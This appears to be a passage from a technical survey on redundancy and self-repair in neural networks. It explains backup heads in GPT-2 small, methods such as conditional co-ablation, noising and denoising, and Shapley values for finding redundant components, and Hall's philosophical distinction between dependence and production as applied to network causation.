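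Dropping whole layers during training should have a more direct effect on self-repair than ordinary dropout, because later layers then receive many training examples in which an earlier layer's entire contribution is missing, as in ablation. It would also answer the objection that ablation puts a network into states that never occurred in training. To address this objection, Wang and Tu trained a translation model with LayerDrop, which switches off whole components at random. Some blocks were still much more important than others, so layer dropping didn't make every block replaceable. Wang and Tu didn't test whether the remaining blocks changed their contributions when one was missing.

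### Other reasons for redundancy

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that self-repair may arise in networks trained without dropout because training occasionally breaks a component by accident, and the network benefits from being able to work without that component. They call this "natural dropout". The idea would be more convincing if someone showed that components break during training and that backups appear afterwards.

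Backup heads may form without dropout, because ordinary text already contains cases where a component does badly. Suppose a name mover adds 2 logits to the right name in most sentences but only 0.5 in confusing ones. A later head that adds more when the name has weak support would reduce the error on the confusing sentences. The same head would also add more if a researcher ablated the name mover. Nobody has shown that backup heads arise this way, but the explanation fits their gradual response in GPT-2 small.

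Residual connections make such responses easy to learn, because every layer receives the sum of earlier layers' outputs. According to McGrath and colleagues, Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that image classifiers with residual connections behave like collections of shallower networks, in which layers often don't depend on each other. This could be why dropout changed the VGG networks in the SemanticLens study but not the ResNets, which have residual connections, though the two designs also differ in other ways.

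McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, as a candidate explanation. A head that mainly does something else might also write slightly in the direction of the right name, and might do so more strongly after an ablation. This could explain weak, scattered support from many heads, but it less easily explains why a few heads would respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

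The best-supported alternative explanation for redundancy is excess capacity. Narrower layers in ResNet50 had less redundancy, and Wang and Tu found that models trained on more data had fewer unimportant blocks, presumably because they had more to learn. Other standard training methods can also matter. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values across a group of examples, made image classifiers consistently more robust to ablation. Spare capacity explains why a network has room for redundancy, but not why some redundant parts add their effects together while others act only after another part is lost. Dropout could still influence which kind develops.

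### The experiment that would decide

The most direct test would train pairs of language models that differ only in dropout, with the same architecture, starting weights and data in the same order. Each setting would need several random seeds, because the choice of backup heads could vary from one training run to the next. Researchers would then turn dropout off, find the main heads for a task such as choosing between Mary and John, and ablate them. The possible effects of dropout would produce different results:

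| Effect of dropout | Intact run | After ablating the main heads |
|---|---|---|
| More sharing | More heads, with smaller and more equal contributions | Other heads contribute what they did before |
| More backups | Little visible change | Supporting heads contribute more |
| More counterweights that oppose the answer | More opposition to the right answer | Opposition weakens |
| None | No change | No change |

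Measuring only the total effect of removing single heads wouldn't be enough, because each of the first three effects can make it smaller. Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the damage from removing each one from the intact model, and this ranking scored 0.60 at picking out the known backups. Their own method, which ranks heads by how much their effect grows once the name movers are removed, scored 0.94. The experiment should therefore measure this growth, with the final scale factor held fixed so that rescaling doesn't add to it.

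It should also record whether each head supported or opposed the answer beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues cite Oskin's study of 18 models, in which the contributions opposing the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those supporting it. When the opposing contributions are that large, a small change in them could easily hide a change in the backups or be mistaken for one.

Because dropout makes language models slightly worse, a difference in self-repair might only reflect a difference in quality. To control for this, researchers could also compare models at points in training where they predict text equally well. They should vary weight decay separately, and include models that lose single attention weights, whole heads or whole layers during training. If backups become stronger only when training removes whole heads or layers, the cause is training the network to work without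 whole components, which ordinary dropout does weakly at most. If backups are just as strong without any dropout, the cause must be the data, the architecture or spare capacity.

A first version wouldn't require new training, because Liu and colleagues released their code and pretrained models. The smaller of their Pythia models has 160 million parameters, close to the size of GPT-2 small.

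## How can redundant and backup parts be found?

Removing every combination of components would expose all the redundancy in a network, but a network with n components has 2ⁿ combinations. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³, far too many to test. Testing small groups is feasible, since 144 heads form only 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. But if four heads are each sufficient, removing any three of them changes nothing, so these tests would miss the redundancy. Researchers therefore need shortcuts, all of which miss some cases.

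### A backup that looks irrelevant

The cheapest shortcut would be to spot backups in the intact run. Gong and colleagues prove that this can fail, using a network with a primary P, a backup b and an irrelevant component n:

Y = P + (1 − P) × b

All three components output 1 in the intact run, and n doesn't affect Y. The formula is the one used earlier for the major and the sergeant.

| Measurement | b | n |
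|---|---|---|
| Value in the intact run | 1 | 1 |
| Change in Y after removing it | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of Y with respect to it | 1 − P = 0 | 0 |
| Change in Y after removing P and then it | −1 | 0 |

Components b and n differ only in the last row. The first three rows, which come from the intact network and from removing one component at a time, are the same for both, so any score calculated from those rows must rank the two components equally.

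The proof covers scores that use these three facts about each component separately, and doesn't rule out other clues. For example, a researcher could look for heads whose outputs grow and shrink with those of a known primary, or trace the weights to see what b connects to. Such clues can show that a component resembles the primary, but not that it would take over.

### Removing the primary first

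Gong and colleagues' own method, conditional co-ablation, measures the last row directly. For the name movers of GPT-2 small, it works like this:

1. Choose a primary set, here the three name movers.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone, and measure how far the output moves from the intact output.
3. Ablate the whole primary set, and take the result as a new baseline.
4. Ablate each of the 141 heads as well, and measure how far the output moves from the new baseline.
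5. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

This takes 2 × 141 + 1 = 283 runs in addition to the intact one. The method needs no right answers, because it measures changes across the whole vocabulary. If vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, and pᵢ is that token's probability in the intact run, then:

Size of effect = sum of pᵢ × (vᵢ − v̄)²

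Here v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and an ablation lowers only the logit of "Mary", by 1. The size is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Lowering both logits by 1 would give 0, because the probabilities wouldn't change.

The small networks from earlier sections show what growth can detect. The table uses the plain size of the change in output, without squaring.

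| Candidate | Effect with A1 or A present | Effect with A1 or A removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 in the OR gate | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Backup B in the early preemption network | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A2 in the AND gate | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Opponent N | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The growth in a candidate's effect after another component is removed separates backups from opponents, which ordinary measures of self-repair can't do. But this growth is the same for overdetermination and preemption. In the OR gate, A2 does what it did before, and its effect grows only because A1 is gone. To tell the two cases apart, we still have to remove A1 while holding the candidate at the value it had in the intact network.

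Gong and colleagues show that growth, the change in a candidate's effect on the logits, equals the sum of all the interactions, of every order, that link the candidate to the primary set. The interaction of two components is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. The interaction of three is whatever part of their joint effect the single effects and pairwise interactions leave unexplained. Suppose that three components each supply 1 and the network caps their sum at 1. Removing any two has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The third component's effect grows from 0 to 1 if the primary set contains the other two, but if the set contains only one of the three, neither of the others' effects grows and the search fails.

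### How well it worked

On the eight known backup heads, comparing the two states mattered more than how effects were measured. Each score below is a ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head.

| Ranking of the 141 heads | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
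| Growth from the first state to the second | 0.941 |

When Gong and colleagues calculated the same growth from gradients instead of ablations, the score was 0.938. Adding up only the pairwise interactions took twice as many runs and gave 0.927, so higher-order interactions contributed little in this circuit.

The recovery also depended on removing the right heads. The score was 0.40 with the matched random sets described earlier, and 0.36 with the induction heads as the primary set. Removing only one name mover still gave a score of 0.94, but removing four unrelated heads along with the correct three lowered the score to 0.74.

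Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were in the top 20. This may be partly because measuring growth favours components that were already strong. When an effect rises from 1.0 to 1.2, its square grows by 0.44, but when an effect rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its square grows by only 0.24. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the ROC-AUC to 0.984, but this can be unreliable for a component with almost no initial effect, because the divisor is close to zero. The other heads in the top eight may not be mistakes. With the name movers removed, holding the chosen eight at their intact outputs caused a drop of 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the known backups.

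The labels came from a similar experiment, in which Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the name movers. To check for circularity, Gong and colleagues made a second list without ablating anything. They chose the weak contributors among the heads that attend to the right name and copy it. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on these five heads, and single ablation scored 0.444.

They then tested whether the method could complete a circuit. Without the backups, the circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's by 0.47 logits. Adding the top eight heads reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. But adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, even though they include only one known backup, so a small gap doesn't show that a researcher has found the right heads.

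The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues ran twelve tests, with three types of prompt for each of four primary sets. They measured how much repair each head carried by holding it at its intact output after removing the primary set. The average rank correlation between growth and repair was only +0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was +0.20 for the name movers and +0.03 for the duplicate token heads. Some disagreement is expected. An overdetermining component like A2 in the OR gate has growth but carries no repair, because holding it at its intact value changes nothing.

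In eight other models, they removed four induction heads together with ten more that the method had chosen. On average, this did 6.7 times as much damage as choosing the ten at random. Choosing them by a gradient-based score from the intact model did slightly more damage, at 6.9 times. So far, the method has clearly outperformed ordinary rankings only in GPT-2 small.

### What noising and denoising measure

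Conditional co-ablation requires a known primary. Comparing noising with denoising doesn't, although it does require a contrasting prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda had noticed that the two tests can disagree, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the exact difference. For a component M:

Pure effect = output on the contrasting prompt with M's original value − output on the contrasting prompt

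Noising effect = output on the original prompt − output on the original prompt with M's contrasting value

Interaction = noising effect − pure effect

Denoising measures the pure effect, which is the effect of M's original value when the rest of the network has its values from the contrasting prompt. Noising measures the pure effect plus the interaction, which is how much M's effect changes when the rest of the network has its original values instead. The same four runs give the pure effect, the interaction and their sum.

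In the table below, A1 and A2 are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, except that A2 is 1.5 in the ADDER gate. The last row uses the preemption network with Y = A1 + B and B = ReLU(A2 − A1).

| Component | Original | Original, component noised | Contrasting, component denoised | Contrasting | Noising effect | Pure effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 in the OR gate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
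| A1 in the AND gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A1 in the ADDER gate | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B in the preemption network | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative interaction is therefore a sign of redundancy, and a positive one is a sign that the component depends on others. The method misses B in the last row because B is 0 on both prompts, so swapping its value has no effect in either direction. The preemption network's other components don't help to classify the network, since A1 and A2 both get the same numbers as A1 in the OR gate.

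Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how far the component's value differs between the prompts, how far everything running alongside it differs, and how strongly the later computation curves. If any of these is zero, so is the interaction. Similar prompts should therefore give similar rankings under both tests, and in GPT-2 small they did. The rank correlation across heads was 0.996 for verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word. On the Mary-and-John task, it was 0.919 when the contrasting prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, and it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about comparing years. In such cases, the list of the most important heads depends as much on the choice of test as on the model.

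With unrelated names, the heads of GPT-2 small show both kinds of error:

| Head | Pure effect (rank) | Interaction | Noising effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, name mover | +2.58 (1) | −2.28 | +0.29 (12) |
| 10.10, backup name mover | +0.48 (4) | −0.37 | +0.11 (20) |
| 5.5, induction | +0.02 (19) | +1.06 | +1.08 (2) |
| 4.11, previous token | +0.00 (62) | +0.45 | +0.45 (7) |

Noising undervalues the strongest name mover, as we would expect if later heads compensate for its loss. It also undervalues the four backups that most resemble name movers, moving them from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128. Ranking by the pure effect instead undervalues the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. All nine are in the top 26 by noising, but only one is by the pure effect. Restoring one of them on the contrasting prompt has little effect, because the heads that would use its signal lack the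 other inputs they need.

A negative interaction doesn't identify which other components share a head's function. Five of the eight backup heads have one, but when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 hardly changed. The effect of head 10.2, whose interaction was only −0.07, grew from +0.05 to +0.31. So a head's interaction with the whole network can suggest that redundancy exists, but finding which components are redundant with each other requires removing particular groups, as in conditional co-ablation.

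Group removal also revealed redundancy that earlier work on the year-comparison task hadn't tested for. Ablating the second MLP layer of GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Denoising could supply the primary set for conditional co-ablation. The three name movers rank first, second and third of all 144 heads by pure effect, but 12th, 142nd and 10th by noising, so denoising would have supplied the right set in this circuit. It can't be relied on to do so in other circuits, because it misses primaries that work only in combination with other heads.

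### Shapley values

Another approach is to average a component's effect over every possible combination of the others. The Shapley value, from game theory, does this by starting with all components removed and adding them back one at a time. A component's value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all orders. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applies this method to the parts of image classifiers, and neuroscientists use the same calculation with lesions at several sites to estimate how much each brain region contributes to a function.

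The Shapley value is the only division of the total that meets three conditions. A component that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable components get equal shares, and if the output is the sum of two measures, each component's share is the sum of its shares of the two measures.

Two components can be added in only two orders. In the OR gate, whichever component comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each gets (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. In the preemption network with A1 and B, adding A1 first gives 1, and adding B then changes nothing. Adding B first also gives 1, because A1 is absent, so again each gets 1/2. The results must match because Shapley values depend only on the output after each possible removal, and the two networks have identical removal tables. B gets half the credit even though it contributed nothing in the intact run and its degree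 of responsibility is 0.

Shapley values don't distinguish an OR gate from an AND gate either. In the AND gate, the second component added raises the output to 1, so each component still gets 1/2.

They can distinguish a backup from an opponent, though. In the two earlier networks where removing A lowered the logit from 3.0 to 2.5, A gets 1.25 in both, but the backup B gets (1.5 + 0)/2 = +0.75 and the opponent N gets (0 − 1.5)/2 = −0.75.

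A list of the highest Shapley values still tends to leave out redundant components. Suppose the output is 1 only if a component R is present along with at least one of A1 and A2. R completes the set in four of the six possible orders, so it gets 2/3, while A1 and A2 get 1/6 each. With more copies, each copy's share would be even smaller.

Computing exact values requires testing all 2ⁿ combinations of components, so Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orders in which to remove them. They save time by treating a network as no longer working once it has lost too many components, and by continuing to sample only components that might still belong in the top group. In a small network, this reduced the number of samples per component from around 100,000 to under 10,000 in most cases.

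They used the method on Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (sets of neurons that apply the same weights across the image). Removing the 20 filters with the highest values lowered its accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random ones did no harm. This shows that the ranking finds important filters, but not that they were redundant, since the damage could come from filters that are each necessary.

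### Group searches and gradients

In an OR gate with three members, a greedy search drops A1, then A2, and keeps A3 because it is the only one left. Chen and colleagues explain that searching in a different order would keep a different member. They recommend running noising and denoising together, which finds all three members and roughly doubles the computation instead of multiplying it with every added component.

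Removing more components can reduce the total damage, but searches that remove more and more components also tend to assume it can't. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped when it was intact but favoured the wrong name when the circuit was ablated.

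Gradients help when even single removals are too expensive. A 1,024-token prompt gives the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 2.7 billion neuron values to test. Attribution patching estimates the effect of noising them all from two forward passes and one backward pass:

Estimated effect = (contrasting value − original value) × slope of the output at the original value

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, correct two errors in this estimate. One occurs when a head's softmax is saturated, so the slope is nearly zero even though a large change would matter. To fix this, they recalculate the softmax exactly and use the slope only for the steps after it.

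The other occurs when a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. Let A = 4, C = 6 − A and Y = A + C. The slope of Y with respect to A is 1 − 1 = 0. If we block the path through C, the slope is 1, and the estimated effect of setting A to 0 is −4. Kramár and colleagues block one layer at a time and average the sizes of the estimates. Blocking a layer means holding it at its intact value, so the procedure resembles Halpern's 2015 test with one layer held fixed. But they then check the highest-ranked components by ordinary noising. Removing A leaves Y at 6, so this check would discard A again. Their method finds components with large total effects faster, but it still misses components like A, whose total effect is near zero.

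To estimate how large an effect they might have missed, they also add noise to random subsets of components and compare the average damage when a component is in the subset with the damage when it isn't. They assume that effects roughly add and treat any deviation from this as a small bias, but that bias is useful for finding redundancy. If each component enters a subset with probability p, the estimated effect of A1 in an OR gate is p, although adding noise to A1 alone has no effect. With ten components that are each sufficient, the estimated effect is only p⁹, so random subsets would be useful mainly for small groups.

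The gap between a component's gradient and the effect of removing it might help find redundant groups, since Ye used it to pick out components that mattered much more together than separately. In the sorting networks, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged only 0.27, compared with 0.72 in networks trained to reverse a sequence. But gradients were also larger in the early layers than in the last, whatever the components did, so researchers can use a large gap to choose which components to remove together, but not to conclude that they are redundant.

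### Comparing the methods

The costs below are for n components and one pair of prompts, or one prompt where a method doesn't need a pair.

| Method | What it detects | What it assumes or needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | Components that are necessary on their own | No other component compensates | n runs |
| Noising and denoising | Signs of redundancy or joint dependence | A contrasting prompt on which the component's value differs | 2n runs |
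| Conditional co-ablation | Components that matter more without a known set | A correct primary set | 2n runs |
| Shapley values | Each component's average share over all combinations | Enough sampled orders | 2ⁿ runs if exact, often thousands of samples per component if not |
| Greedy search | One set of components that is enough | The order of testing doesn't matter, and further removals don't help | n runs |
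| Corrected gradients | Large single-removal effects | The later computation is close to linear | A few forward passes and one backward pass per layer, plus checks |
| Holding a candidate at its intact value after removing the primary | Whether the candidate's response restores the output | A known primary and a candidate | 1 run per candidate |

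## Is a cause what makes a difference or what produces the output?

Every method for finding redundant parts compares runs of a network, so it measures what difference a component makes. People also think of a cause as something that produces its effect. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle by hitting it, even if Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. *Two Concepts of Causation* (Hall, 2004) argues that making a difference and producing an effect are separate relations, and that philosophers have failed to find one definition of "cause" because the word covers both.

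Hall calls them dependence and production. Dependence is the counterfactual dependence that removal tests look for. Production is harder to define, but Hall assigns it three features:

- **Transitivity.** If C produces D and D produces E, then C produces E.
- **Locality.** An unbroken chain of events in space and time connects a cause to its effect.
- **Intrinsicness.** Whether a process is causal depends only on the process and the laws of nature, and not on its surroundings.

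### How the two come apart

Overdetermination and preemption count against dependence as a complete account of causation. Hall borrows an extreme case from Steve Yablo, in which Suzy throws a rock that shatters a bottle. Billy has also thrown a Smart Rock, equipped with a computer and an engine, which would have shattered the bottle in exactly the same way and at the same time if Suzy's throw had differed at all. Her throw therefore produces the shattering, even though nothing about the shattering, including its timing, depends on it.

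The opposite case is what Hall calls double prevention. Suzy is now flying a bomber, and Billy is her escort. Hundreds of miles away from her, he shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have shot her down, and she bombs her target without ever knowing about it. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, because he prevented something that would have prevented it. But the shot has none of the features of production:

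- No chain of events runs from Billy's shot to Suzy's plane.
- If the enemy's base had been about to call him home, the shot and the flight could have been exactly the same, but the bombing wouldn't have depended on the shot.
- The enemy was in the air only because his alarm clock woke him that morning. The shot depends on the alarm and the bombing depends on the shot, but it would be absurd to say that the alarm helped to cause the bombing.

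Omissions raise the same problem. The bombing depends on the enemy's absence, but nothing connects an absence to Suzy's plane. Anyone who counts only producers as causes must therefore deny that Billy's shot or the enemy's absence caused the bombing. Dowe accepts this in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, where he holds that preventers and omissions aren't causes. Hall says they are causes, but only in the dependence sense. He admits he has no proof that the features divide neatly between two relations, and treats the division as a working hypothesis.

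### What connects a producer to its effect?

The philosopher Wesley Salmon first defined a causal process as one that can transmit a mark, as a rock in flight would carry a scratch. But whether a process can transmit a mark depends on what would happen if it were marked, so this definition relies on counterfactuals. Froeyman argues in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories* that it amounts to a counterfactual theory. Salmon later defined causal processes by their transmission of an invariant quantity instead, as Dowe recounts in *Causality and Conserved Quantities*.

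In Dowe's version, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. Two such processes interact causally when their paths cross and the objects exchange some of that quantity. Only Suzy's rock passes momentum to the bottle, so only hers breaks it.

Illari (2010), in *Why Theories of Causality Need Production*, objects that most sciences don't deal in quantities like energy and momentum. Researchers who say that smoking causes cancer, for instance, don't track momentum. The objection also applies to a neural network running on a computer chip. Current flows through the chip whether a neuron's value is 0 or 5, so tracing the energy wouldn't tell us which neuron produced the answer.

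Illari therefore develops John Collier's proposal that a cause transmits information to its effect. Two parts of a system belong to the same information channel if the state of one lets us infer something about the state of the other. In Salmon's example of an electronic garage door, the channel runs from the button through the radio signal to the motor. Illari argues that this account applies across the sciences and can also cover causation by absences.

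She also identifies a use that only the concept of production has, which is to rule out proposed causes that nothing could link to the effect. Scientists often reject a cause for this reason, for instance if its influence would have to travel faster than light. Layer order rules out causes in a transformer in the same way. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 of GPT-2 small can't respond to name movers in their own layer, however much their measured contributions grow.

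An information account must still distinguish the information a part carries from the information the system uses. *Signals that make a difference* argues that a well-known measure for signalling networks captures only what the signals carry, and that measuring information flow requires treating the network as a causal one. Researchers who probe neural networks face the same problem, since a probe can read a name from neurons that no later layer uses. To find out whether the network uses the name, they have to intervene on those neurons and test whether the output depends on them, so the information account again relies on dependence.

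Hall's own definition of production doesn't need a transferred quantity. It works in four steps:

1. A set of events is sufficient for an effect if the effect would follow from those events alone, with nothing else happening at that time.
2. The set is minimally sufficient if it contains no event that it could do without.
3. If there is exactly one minimally sufficient set at every moment leading up to the effect, its members are the producers. Hall adds a check that the sets at different moments fit together.
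4. If there are several such sets, we look for a simpler situation with only one. An event is a producer if its chain in the simpler situation also occurs in the real one.

Hall doesn't discuss trained networks, but we can apply his definition to the preemption network Y = A1 + ReLU(A2 − A1), with A1 and A2 both at 1. Either component alone is enough to make Y = 1. If we set A2 to 0, the chain consists of A1 = 1 and Y = 1, which both also occur in the intact run. If we set A1 to 0, the chain from A2 passes through a ReLU that outputs 1, but that ReLU outputs 0 in the intact run, so the chain is missing there. So A1 is a producer and A2 isn't. Beckers and Vennekens give a simpler version for neuron diagrams, in which a producer is connected to the effect by a path of firing neurons.

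### What could a transformer conserve?

Mueller considers whether interpretability researchers could adopt a conserved-quantity theory. For networks such as LSTMs, which carry a state vector from one time step to the next, he suggests describing causes as components that write to that vector or erase from it. He leaves open what the conserved quantity in a transformer might be.

The residual stream is the obvious candidate for a conserved quantity, but it doesn't conserve any total. (This comparison is ours, not Mueller's.) Whatever a component writes stays in the sum until the last layer, much as momentum stays with a moving rock. But a billiard ball slows down when it sets another in motion, whereas an attention head copies "Mary" from one token's stream to another without taking anything from the first. MLP layers also add new vectors. A head's attention weights sum to 1, but they only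 determine how much the head reads from each token.

That may be enough for a weaker kind of production, in which a component helps to produce an output if its write is one of the terms that sum to that output. In one respect, production is easier to trace in a transformer than in physics, because researchers can save every write separately and identify exactly which vector came from which head. Wheeler (2018), in *How to Find Productive Causes in Big Data*, illustrates an argument of Dowe's by imagining Billy and Suzy pushing a car uphill together. We can measure how much momentum each of them supplies, but we can't identify any part of the car's momentum as Suzy's. Wheeler concludes that a theory of production should track amounts, not the identity of what is passed on.

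### Do direct effects measure production?

If writing to the stream counts as production, a component's direct effect should measure production, while its total effect measures dependence. No source cited here proposes this pairing, so we test it on six small cases. Each number is the change in output when we set the component to zero.

| Component | Direct effect | Total effect | Does it help to produce the output? |
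|---|---|---|---|
| Primary with a silent backup | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| The silent backup | 0 | 0 | No |
| One of two contributors that each add 6 | −6 | −6 | Yes |
| One of two contributors of 1, with the sum capped at 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A write of 2 that a later component erases | −2 | 0 | Unclear |
| A head that only steers another head's attention | 0 | −3.2 | Unclear |

The match holds in the first three rows. In particular, the direct effect credits the primary and not the backup, as Hall's definition does.

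Measuring direct effects fails for the capped sum, where both components contribute but neither has a direct effect. A direct effect is a comparison with a run that didn't happen, so it can also miss overdetermined causes. To see production here, we have to look at the sum before the cap, where each component adds 1 to a total of 2. A transformer's final logits have no such cap, so this failure mainly affects computations inside components, such as a saturated softmax.

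We can reasonably describe the erased write in two ways. Either the first component pushed the logit up by 2 and the other pushed it down by 2, or the first component's write never reached the output. The arithmetic is the same for both descriptions, and we assume the first when we use the direct effect.

Sometimes a third component reads a component's write before another erases it. Suppose A writes 2, M copies that 2 into the output, E then writes −2 to erase A's write, and the rest of the network adds 3. The output is 3 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 5. Removing A lowers it to 3 whether or not we let M and E respond, so the direct and total effects are both −2. They agree only by coincidence, because the total effect comes from the route through M, while the direct effect counts the write that E cancelled.

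Direct effects on the output also capture only the last link in a causal chain. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example, the early head that copies "Nobel" has no direct effect on the logit of "Prize", but it surely helps produce the answer. Tracing the answer back to that head requires measuring components' direct effects on each other, one link at a time.

### Heads that steer other heads

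The last row of the table resembles a real case. Wang and colleagues found that in the Mary-and-John task, the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small turn the name movers' attention away from "John". In our own reading, this is double prevention, because attention to "John" would have taken weight away from "Mary", and the S-inhibition heads prevent this.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover would give each name an attention weight of 0.5. An S-inhibition head lowers the name mover's score for "John" by 2.2, which changes the weights to 0.9 for "Mary" and 0.1 for "John". If full attention to a name adds 4 to that name's logit, "Mary" now leads by 4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.2. Without the S-inhibition head, neither name would lead, even though that head contributes nothing to the final sum.

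The comparison with Billy is imperfect, because no chain of events joins his shot to Suzy's plane, whereas the S-inhibition head writes a vector to the stream that the name mover reads. Hall discusses a closer parallel, a neuron that fires only if it receives both of two inputs. Seen from outside, both inputs produce its firing. Inside, a smaller set of neurons produces the firing, and one input merely blocks something that would have blocked the other. Hall concludes that either description can be correct, depending on the level at which we describe the system. Similarly, the S-inhibition head helps to produce the name mover's output if we treat the name mover as one component, but it is a double preventer if we look at the separate attention scores.

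Even the scores can be ambiguous. With only two tokens, lowering the score of "John" by 2.2 gives the same weights as raising the score of "Mary" by 2.2. Real sentences contain more tokens, which allows a test. If the S-inhibition heads only suppress "John", the weights on all the other tokens, including "Mary", should rise by the same factor.

### Difficulties for production in networks

**Contributions depend on how we divide the network.** Suppose a layer writes the vector (3, −1), and a logit is the sum of the two entries, which is 2. One direction seems to support the answer by 3 and the other to oppose it by 1. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new direction contributes the whole 2 and the other contributes nothing. Neither direction now opposes the answer, although the network computes the same logit. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) show more generally in *How Causal Abstraction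 Underpins Computational Explanation* that we can translate one causal model into another with different variables without losing any information.

One reply is that some divisions are less arbitrary than others. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, and each head has its own attention pattern. A whole head's contribution to a logit also stays the same when we rotate the axes. Dependence has the same problem, since the effect of setting a direction to zero changes with the axes. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, deny that a network has one correct decomposition, and would judge each decomposition by how well it serves the researcher's purpose.

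**Normalisation makes a component's contribution depend on what other components write.** If a head writes 6 in the direction of a logit and the final scale factor divides this by 2, the head contributes 3. If an unrelated component enlarges the residual stream until the factor is 3, the contribution falls to 2, although the head's output is unchanged. This conflicts with intrinsicness. We can respond by treating the scale factor as a background condition, like the air through which Suzy's rock flies. The ratios between contributions also stay the same, because the factor divides them all equally.

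An activation of zero isn't the absence of an event, but Hall's definition of production seems to treat it as one. The definition depends on what would follow if nothing else happened, which in a network seems to mean setting everything else to zero. It also implies that omissions never produce anything. Suppose a neuron N is 0 for place names and 1 for other words, and Y = 1 − N. For a place name, Y is 1 and N is silent, so N doesn't seem to produce Y's value. But a neuron N′ = 1 − N would carry the same information, and with Y = N′ it would be active and count as a producer.

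Mueller notes that zero ablation makes sense for units whose default value is 0, such as the features found by sparse autoencoders. These autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero on any given input. For other components, we could measure a contribution against a baseline, such as the value on a contrasting prompt. N then contributes 1 on a place name, because it is 1 lower there than on another word. But this measures how the output differs from what it would have been with another value, so the production account again relies on counterfactuals, as it did with Salmon's marks.

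**Inhibition does much of the work.** Two formulas that have already served to build OR gates give the same output for every x:

x − ReLU(x − 1)

1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 1, both formulas give 1. In the first, the 1 comes from x itself. In the second, the 1 is a constant, and x only silences the neuron that would have cancelled it, which is double prevention. If only producers count as causes, x causes the output in the first network but not in the second, even though no experiment that only varies x and measures the output could tell the networks apart.

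The same thing happens outside networks. Illari recounts Schaffer's argument that pulling a trigger fires a gun by removing a catch that was holding back a spring. If double prevention isn't causation, pulling the trigger doesn't cause the shot. Dowe replies by calling such cases "quasi-causation" and defining them with counterfactuals. Hall's levels of description offer another reply, because x helps to produce the output if we treat the whole gate as one component. A supporter of production could also accept the difference between the two formulas, because they describe different mechanisms. This last reply is reasonable if we want to know how a network works, but not if we want a list of everything that matters to its output.

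### Why chains of dependence break

Dependence has its own difficulty, because it doesn't always pass along a chain. In an example that Mueller credits to Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

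A small network has the same structure. Let A be the boulder, B the ducking and Y the survival:

B = A

Y = 1 − ReLU(A − B)

| Change | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lewis's chains of dependence would make the boulder a cause of the survival. Hall can explain why that sounds wrong. The survival depends on the ducking because ducking prevents a collision that would have prevented the survival, but the ducking doesn't produce the survival. Since only production is transitive on Hall's account, it doesn't follow that the boulder caused the survival.

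Transitivity can also make a production account count too many things as causes. Suppose a head drives one neuron that adds 2 to the right answer's logit and another that subtracts 3 from it. The head helps produce the first neuron's activity, so by transitivity it helps produce the answer, even though removing the head would raise the answer's logit by 1.

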